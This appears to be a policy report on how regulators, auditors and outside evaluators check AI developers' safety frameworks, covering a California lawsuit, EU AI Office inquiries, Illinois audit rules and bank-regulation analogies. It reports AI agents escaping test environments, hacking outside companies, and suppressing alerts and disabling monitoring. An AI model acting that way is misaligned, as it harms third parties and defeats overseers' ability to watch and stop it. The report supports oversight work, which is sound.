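In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the European Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly.

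The incidents raise doubts about whether the frameworks were adequate. A capability threshold typically determines which safeguards a model needs before release, but these models caused damage during testing. Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because evaluators often switch off a model's refusals to see everything it can do. A framework therefore needs rules for testing, including how the developer will isolate the model, who will watch it and when they will stop it. Those rules have to apply before the developer knows whether the model has crossed a threshold, because the developer runs the tests to find out.

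The incidents also raise questions about adherence. In a multistate letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment, which was meant to be secure and isolated, really was. A regulator can check a promise of isolation more easily than most promises about thresholds, because it can ask who tested the environment, when and with what result, without having to settle how dangerous the model was.

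OpenAI accepted some of this criticism. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI could have bound itself to such monitoring by adding it to its own framework, which SB 53 already requires it to follow. An amendment would also bind its competitors, which is a fair reason to want one.

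OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September. The company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Until then, OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

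### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He had said at a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

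The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of falsely telling the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

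SB 53 punishes developers that break their own safety rules, but the complaint's caption instead cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Using these laws has practical advantages for the state. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53's main sanction is a capped penalty. The unfair competition law also lets him rely on misleading assurances that OpenAI made anywhere, not only in its framework. OpenAI's request for an amendment implies that SB 53 doesn't yet expressly require monitoring during training.

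If the state wins, vague frameworks will protect developers less than they do now. A lawyer can still word a threshold so loosely that nobody can prove a breach, but the company's public statements about careful testing could be used against it.

The complaint also says the state learned little from its subpoenas because OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. It did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

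That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. It also includes only the cases OpenAI noticed. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so it may have missed some cases. A regulator that receives such a count should ask how the developer defines a loss of control and when its monitoring wasn't working.

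Other states have used similar laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands information from OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Four private groups have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). A ruling in this private suit on what the companies owed the public would affect how attorneys general bring later cases.

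### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that have to deal with the Office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation of the requests on 26 August.

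Accounts also differ on which companies had to answer which questions. Borak describes requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and how they train their models. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One, about safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Mätzler likewise says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

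Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told reporters that the safety questions went to the largest companies (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Most of the 30 or so companies therefore probably didn't have to explain how they control severe risks.

Virkkunen also said that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, about the incidents.

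| Sent | Recipients | Questions | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Developers of the most advanced models | What protections they have, how they use outside experts to test models, and how they monitor models after release | Virkkunen said in November that the Office was analysing the replies |
| 24 August | More than 30 companies | How they comply with copyright rules, and what data they trained on | No result made public |
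| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents happened, which models caused them, how they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards | The Office was assessing the replies |

The August safety questions were mostly about whether a developer has certain practices. Neither Virkkunen nor her spokesmen have publicly described a question about where a developer sets its thresholds or why. The Office may have asked privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever challenged a tier.

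The November questions come closer to checking whether frameworks stay up to date. According to Uuk, the Office asked how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A developer that says it changed nothing will have to explain why its framework was still adequate after its agents had attacked other companies. If it lists major changes, the Office can look for them in the framework's changelog. The developer could quietly drop any change that appears only in its reply.

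Virkkunen said developers had reported incidents to the Office, as required, but the Office still had no overall picture. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, so an event trigger could not have taken effect before then.

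Mätzler notes that the August letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could affect whether developers have to answer. According to Mondaq, companies may decline simple requests about AI systems, the products built on models, although a misleading answer can still bring a fine. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says that ignoring a request can bring a fine. No developer is known to have tested this by refusing to answer.

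In early December, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*), although some news reports in October had already referred to an EU investigation. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed.

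### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence because the models escaped during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the site that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

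This position is awkward if frameworks are meant to prevent harm. Two developers could test equally dangerous models with equally poor isolation, and the law would apply only to the one whose model happened to escape. The AI Office would also have no authority over the isolation until it had failed.

The Office could avoid most of this problem by starting from the models the two companies already sell in the EU. Both companies have signed the Code, which lists a serious incident as one of the grounds for an early framework assessment. An escape during testing is evidence about how well a company monitors its agents and predicts what they will do. The company probably uses many of the same staff and methods for its released models. The Office could therefore ask whether the framework is still adequate for those models, even if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover the one that escaped.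 Bloomberg's sources describe a more direct argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has considered either argument.

### What the AI Office has to work with

Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. The Office then added 38 people, as Financial Express reported at the end of July. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff worked on safety, the total would be 78, about half the recommended number.

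The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Virkkunen convened them on 9 October to discuss the incidents, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since chaired the panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Its members can advise the Office on what to ask, but the Office still needs its own staff to read thousands of pages of model reports and test records.

People inside and around the companies can tell the Office things that don't appear in any document. The Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, one of these routes covers only breaches of the general-purpose rules by developers that have placed the model in question on the EU market. Those rules include the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a customer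 could use the route to report that a developer's safeguards had stopped working. An employee worried about an unreleased model might not be able to use it, even though employees are the people most likely to know that the company skipped a promised test.

The Office has had more trouble getting access to models. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but still had no access to it, although AISI had already tested it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* contrasts this with OpenAI's offer to give the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access, so Anthropic may not have refused. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

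Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the Office's powers took effect in August. Regulators also need a secure place to test models, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in their hands too. When a reporter asked in May how the Commission would protect such a model, the spokesperson gave no details. By September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The December statement that the Commission had only sent requests for information implies that it hadn't yet used its power to test either company's models.

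In an open letter described by Uuk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories note that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including how much compute a developer used and how its models scored in evaluations.

The Office also publishes guidance, which costs less than testing and can narrow the range of excuses. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released in October, interprets the Code's Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for severe risks. The framework has to describe how the developer divides up four responsibilities:

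- **Risk oversight:** supervising the whole process, usually from the board.
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks that come from one's own research or products.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work, as a chief risk officer would.
- **Risk assurance:** telling the board whether the process works, as an internal auditor or outside assessor would.

The report includes a checklist for this part of the Code. It also covers the duties to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and draws on good practice in other dangerous industries.

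The Office could use a checklist like this to fault several frameworks without running any tests, because many of those that Stelling and colleagues scored didn't mention a risk executive or internal audit. The checklist also helps with vague thresholds. If the invented developer's product manager decides that an eleven-point gain is not "significant", the Office can ask who holds the assurance role and whether that person agreed.

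### How an assessment of one framework would run

No public record shows the AI Office taking a framework from first reading to final decision, so this example combines steps it has taken with steps the law allows. Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code and sells a model in the EU. The model scored 66% on the developer's 400 virology questions, below the developer's 70% threshold. The developer promises in its framework to run a full retest every six months, but an employee tells the AI Office that it skipped the most recent one.

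1. **The Office finds a reason to look.** It should already have the framework, because signatories must send it. The employee's report tells it where to start. *Seen in part: incidents have led to inquiries, but no case that began with a whistleblower is public.*

2. **Staff compare the text with the Code.** They find that the 70% threshold is measurable but "significant help" is not. They also look for tiers on all four required risks, at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, a safety margin and a named person for each responsibility. *Inferred: the Office has not published a review of any framework.*

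3. **The Office sends a general request.** It asks what safeguards the developer has, which outsiders tested the model and how it monitors use. *Seen in August 2026.*

4. **It follows up with specific questions.** For this developer, it would request the date and full results of every test, the reasons for choosing 70%, and the latest framework assessment. *Seen in part: the November questions were specific, but the public descriptions concern incidents rather than thresholds.*

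5. **Staff judge adherence and adequacy separately.** If the developer has no record of the retest, it broke its framework, however safe the model is. The safety margin is another matter. Given the six points that outside testers have gained over the developer's own staff, the true score could be 72%. The developer followed its numerical threshold as written but left no room for error. *Seen in part: the Office is assessing replies, but it hasn't published the standards it applies.*

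6. **The Office tests the model.** If the developer's answers are insufficient, it would run the same questions with better tools and record each run. *Inferred: the Commission is still building its test environments.*

7. **The Commission opens formal proceedings.** The developer may object that the Office used tools no real attacker would have, or that exam scores say little about laboratory work. The second objection could backfire, because the developer chose the exam as its threshold. *Inferred: Bloomberg's sources expected the first proceedings in December or January.*

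8. **The case ends in commitments, a required measure, a fine or no action.** The developer might offer to add safeguards at a measured 64% and to let outsiders confirm each retest. The Commission could make that offer binding. *Inferred: there has been no such outcome.*

9. **The Office checks the next version.** It confirms that the new trigger is in the framework as well as in the settlement, and that the next retest took place. *Inferred.*

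The AI Office sent its first requests in August and was assessing replies to its second round of questions about three and a half months later. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 80% in three and a half. By step 9, the developer will probably be selling a different model. The Office should therefore ask in every round which model the developer plans to release next and which version of the framework will apply to it, so that its decision doesn't cover only a model that customers have stopped using.

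## Independent evaluators and auditors

The AI Office has too few staff to rerun every developer's tests and read every log, so it will have to rely partly on outsiders. Their work, much of which is called "auditing", covers three jobs that need different access and prove different things. The hypothetical developer that restricts any model scoring 70% on its virology questions illustrates how these jobs differ.

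| Job | What the outsider needs | What the outsider might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model without its usual safeguards, plus tools, computing power and time | The model scores 71%, though the developer's staff measured 66% | Whether 70% is where real danger starts |
| Auditing adherence | Test logs, internal messages and interviews with staff | Staff skipped a retest that the framework promised | Whether the test was worth running |
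| Judging adequacy | The threat model, the raw data behind the thresholds, and knowledge of the danger itself | Novices fail at laboratory work, which the exam doesn't test | Whether the developer keeps to its framework |

A good result in one job is weak evidence about the others. For example, a developer that runs every promised test on time will pass an audit of adherence even if the tests are useless. An evaluator can measure a model's abilities precisely without learning whether the managers who released it read the result.

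### Outside testers under the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* uses outside parties mainly for testing. Appendix 3 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models, but developers still assess their own frameworks.

Evaluators must get adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since refusals can hide its abilities. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's activations (the numbers that pass through its network), its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next token) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). A chain of thought can reveal, for instance, that the model detected it was being tested. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders need to examine a model's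 internals because some risks don't show in its answers. External evaluators often get much less access than this.

Evaluators also need time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer has to bring evaluators in about a month before launch. The model may still change during that month, so a regulator should ask how the tested version differs from the released one.

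Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions, or the model's answers to them, without permission. Otherwise, a developer could train its next model on the questions and make that model's score meaningless.

A signatory doesn't need outside testers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. This exemption should rarely cover a company's most capable model, because that model usually outscores its predecessors.

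Another exemption, which could matter more, lets a developer go ahead without an evaluator if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office is trying to settle who counts as a qualified independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a July workshop where the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the risk in question, be skilled at testing for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants, experts from 19 organisations, generally liked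 the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

Scores would help the Office reject an unsuitable evaluator. But a strict scoring system would leave fewer eligible evaluators and make it easier for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one. The Office could prevent this by publishing a list of evaluators that meet its standard. A developer whose search had failed would then have to explain why it hired no one on the list.

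### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks. Governor Pritzker signed the requirement, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. Akerman, a law firm, notes that California and New York make developers publish frameworks but have no clear way of verifying that developers follow them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's yearly audits as a significant step beyond those states' laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

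The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates. The duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited both start on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that deals with frameworks, which means checking that the developer:

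- has described its thresholds and the other required subjects, and follows what it wrote;
- reviews the framework every year, and publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days;
- publishes the required report when it releases a new model;
- makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

To check the last of these, the auditor has to compare the company's public claims with its internal records. California is trying to make the same comparison in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but only after an incident and with the few documents it got through subpoenas.

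The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are any good. The closest requirement is that the developer review its framework every year and then update it "as appropriate". An auditor might argue that a developer that kept a useless threshold hadn't done this, but the developer could reply that the act lets it choose its thresholds. If the invented developer's staff decided that an eleven-point gain wasn't "significant help", the auditor could confirm that they had met and decided, and would probably have to report that the company had complied.

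The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. This assessment could reveal more than the finding on compliance, because a framework is unlikely to stop a release if no executive is responsible for it.

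The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not mention a right to test a model. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they may learn no more than the public does. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation.

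The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act. The EU's AI Office can demand unredacted records, but it has no yearly audit to help it decide what to examine.

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a wider shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. It compares the law's audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. For thresholds, this description slightly overstates the assurance an audit provides. An audit can show that a developer uses its threshold as intended, but a threshold that works as intended can still miss a dangerous model.

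According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft bill under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Illinois has prepared for a federal law and could let developers comply with it instead of the state's own rules if it required equivalent audits and incident reports.

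### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws on outside auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from performing these audits starting 1 January 2029.

To register, an auditor must list its certifications, describe its services in no more than 500 words and file its standard procedure. It doesn't have to show that it is competent, and the state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. Stricter rules apply once an audit begins. An auditor can't review its own earlier work for the company, or assign anyone who held a position of responsibility there in the area being audited during the previous 12 months.

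Lawmakers relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The agency that keeps the register can obtain information if it investigates a complaint against an auditor. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which would help a regulator that obtained it.

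SB 813, as signed, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants have to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, so developers should learn more about an auditor's competence from designation than from registration. An earlier draft would have gone further by having the state itself publish standards for deciding whether an AI system substantially exceeded the minimum legal requirements, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

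| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo an audit** | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, under this act | Nobody; the act says so expressly |
| **What the outsider checks** | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Risks from an AI system or model |
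| **Against what standard** | The act and the framework, using generally accepted auditing standards | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Methods that the organisation proposes when it applies |
| **Who sees the result** | The developer; the public and the state get redacted copies | The audited company | The act doesn't say; the state and legislature get yearly reports on the organisation's methods |

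SB 813 could still affect developers through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers would therefore have a reason to get a favorable audit before anything went wrong, and to choose an auditor likely to give them one.

### An outside review of a risk report

None of these laws requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's thresholds are adequate. METR did something close to this when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, contrary to the company's conclusion.

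An auditor working under the Illinois rules would have checked only whether Anthropic had applied the threshold as its policy describes. The auditor might well have found that it had, since the policy leaves so much to the company's judgement. METR could disagree with the company's conclusion because it assessed the evidence for itself.

The review covered one kind of risk at one company, and it took place because that company invited METR. Other developers can decline to invite a reviewer who might disagree with them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request reviews, but the trust is part of the company's governance. A regulator that wanted independent opinions on thresholds would do better to choose the reviewer itself.

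### Evaluators who work inside the company

A reviewer who arrives after the developer has written its report sees the evidence the developer has collected. An embedded evaluator can watch the work as it happens, with what the European Commission calls "employee-like access" to the developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

Such an evaluator could do all three jobs. At the hypothetical developer, it could rerun the virology test, notice that nobody had scheduled the next one, and sit in on the meeting where staff decided what "significant" meant. It could also check how well a test environment was isolated before an agent escaped from it, whereas an auditor who comes once a year would probably check too late.

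In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. If the companies write these pledges into their frameworks, California can enforce them under SB 53, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would have to check compliance.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic used the company's internal evidence but covered only one question. An embedded evaluator should be free to investigate anything it comes across.

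The AI Office is still working out how embedded evaluation should work. On 27 November it invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. It wants to know how long evaluators should stay, who settles a dispute if they want to widen their inquiry, and on what grounds a developer may delay publication. It also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators and whether individuals should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Rotation matters because someone who has worked beside a company's staff for two years may come to share their view of what is safe.

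Governments have also sought voluntary promises. On 9 November, the French presidency announced a declaration in which governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, supported independent assessments of AI models. Libnanews (2026) reports that the assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The companies also undertook to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The announcement included no timetable and no sanctions for companies that do nothing. A public directory would help regulators in countries that can't test models themselves, but only if evaluators and developers don't treat every unwelcome result as sensitive.

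### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. SB 813 puts the same condition on payments to the organisations that California will designate.

These rules protect an auditor's fee only for the current year. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. It will receive the first $3 million whatever it reports, but a harsh report could cost it the other $12 million, because Illinois lets a developer choose a new auditor every year. A fixed term of several years would weaken this incentive to be lenient, as would having the regulator assign auditors from an approved list, with developers only paying the bill.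 The federal draft bill would also help, because auditors would need a government licence, which they could lose by being too lenient.

### Too few qualified evaluators

Independence is harder to insist on when few people can do the work. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. A rough calculation shows how many the EU Code might need. Suppose the seven signatories with published frameworks each launch three models a year that need outside tests for the Code's four specified risks. At 20 business days per test, that makes

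7 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 1,680 working days,

or about eight teams working all year. This is a small number for an industry with the revenues of frontier AI, but the teams aren't interchangeable. A group that can judge a simulated cyberattack can't necessarily run a trial of laboratory skills. Companies also tend to launch competing models close together, so the teams would be idle in some months and overbooked in others. And a strict ban on reviewing one's own work, like the one in AB 1405, means that an organisation that helped design a developer's tests can't later audit them.

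Christoph recommends an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months, and a common report format. Each report would identify the model version, the evaluator's access, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the statistical tests. A regulator in another country could then use the result without paying for a duplicate test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has since published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they can, so that others can judge a test's quality and limits and repeat it where feasible.

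Some businesses think it is too early to regulate auditors. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and that a register of auditors without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The final act partly allows for this lack of standards by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But regulators can't simply wait for standards, because without audits, firms have little work through which to develop them, and developers' own reports would remain the main evidence in the meantime.

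### Secret evidence and vague promises

Outside access also creates the risk that an evaluator will leak a version of a model without safeguards, or that thieves will steal it from an evaluator with weaker security than the developer's. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have suitable security, and Illinois lets developers restrict audits to their premises and limit note-taking and copying.

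These restrictions can make an audit harder to check. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years, which they can't do if the developer won't let them take any documents away. A developer could keep these records in its own secure storage and give a regulator access to them. The AI Office has also raised the question of how a report should handle redactions, for instance by indicating what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Requiring this would help readers of a heavily redacted report, who otherwise can't tell whether the missing pages support or undermine the auditor's conclusions.

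Even an honest, expert auditor with full access can't verify a promise as vague as "may consider". A developer with vague thresholds could pass its audit every year, while a rival with precise ones reported a deviation each time it ran a test late. The public might then wrongly trust the developer with vague thresholds more.

Auditors could avoid this by judging each commitment separately as "kept", "broken" or "impossible to tell". For the invented developer, the auditor would report that it broke its promise to retest and that the "significant help" threshold is too vague to judge. In Illinois, the second finding would embarrass the company but wouldn't by itself show a violation. The AI Office could do more with it, because the Code requires tiers to be measurable. If an auditor has seen all the records and still can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that is good evidence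 that the tier isn't measurable.

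## What other supervised industries show

Companies in other industries already write their own risk limits, and regulators have to check them. European banks calculate how much capital they need with models they built themselves, and British nuclear and offshore operators write the argument that their own sites are safe. Stelling and colleagues used industries like these as a standard for what a framework should contain. The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from the banks, because researchers could compare the risks the banks reported with the losses that followed.

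### How a bank gets a risk model approved

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the standard approach, nearly all unsecured company loans count in full towards this requirement, but under the internal ratings-based approach, how much a loan counts (its risk weight) depends on the bank's own estimates, especially of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs, just as a lower test score can mean an AI developer doesn't have to add safeguards.

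*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors approved these models from 2007. A bank submitted a plan for moving its loan portfolios to the new approach, usually within five years. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured credit risk well. The supervisor could delay a portfolio's move until it was satisfied. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults.

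No AI developer needs this kind of approval, even under the EU Code. A three-year trial would be impractical for most AI tests, because they tend to become outdated sooner as models improve.

Banks also need to report changes to an approved model. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, sets out three classes in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026):

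- For a material change, the bank needs permission first.
- For a less important change, it must notify the supervisor at least two months ahead, and the supervisor can object in that time.
- For a minor change, it notifies the supervisor afterwards.

The class of a change depends partly on a list of types of change and partly on a numerical threshold. A change is material if it reduces the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets weighted by risk) by more than a set amount, whatever the bank calls the change. An AI regulator could likewise treat a change to a framework as material if it would weaken the safeguards on any of the developer's existing models.

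This system has overloaded bank supervisors. EBA found that banks' requests were taking up capacity that supervisors needed to investigate their own concerns, and were delaying improvements to the models. The European Central Bank carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and more than 90% of them began with a bank's request, according to its press release (ECB, 2026).

The EBA's draft therefore classes fewer changes as material. The ECB has also stopped making banks wait for an inspection in most cases. From 1 October 2026, a bank can use a materially changed model shortly after submitting a complete application if its internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules. But until the ECB has inspected the model, the bank's risk weights can't fall below 98% of their current level. If a new model would cut them by 10%, the bank gets only a 2% cut until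 the inspection.

The AI Office could adopt the same principle. A developer that raised a threshold could start using its new test immediately but would keep the old safeguards until the office had checked the evidence. A bad revision would then do little harm before the office reviewed it. The office would have far fewer requests to review than the ECB, since only seven signatories have published frameworks. It has no express power to impose such a rule in general, but it could accept a developer's binding commitment to follow one.

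### What banks reported when capital depended on it

German supervisors approved portfolios one at a time, so a bank's capital requirement could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, with data on 1,603 German banks between 2008 and 2012. The 45 banks that adopted the new approach made about half of the loans.

The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of these 45 banks in the same year, and compared the banks' estimates of the probability that each company would default. Estimates that determined how much capital a bank needed were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital requirement gave a company a 1% chance of default, a bank whose estimate did would typically have reported between 0.71% and 0.78%.

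| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans that were rated safer defaulted more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. By the researchers' rough calculation, banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if the requirement had been based on actual defaults.

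The financial crisis could explain why banks underestimated defaults in general, but not why the same banks' other estimates were about right or slightly too high. The approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but the probabilities they produced were too low overall. An AI test has the same fault if it ranks models correctly but understates what all of them can do.

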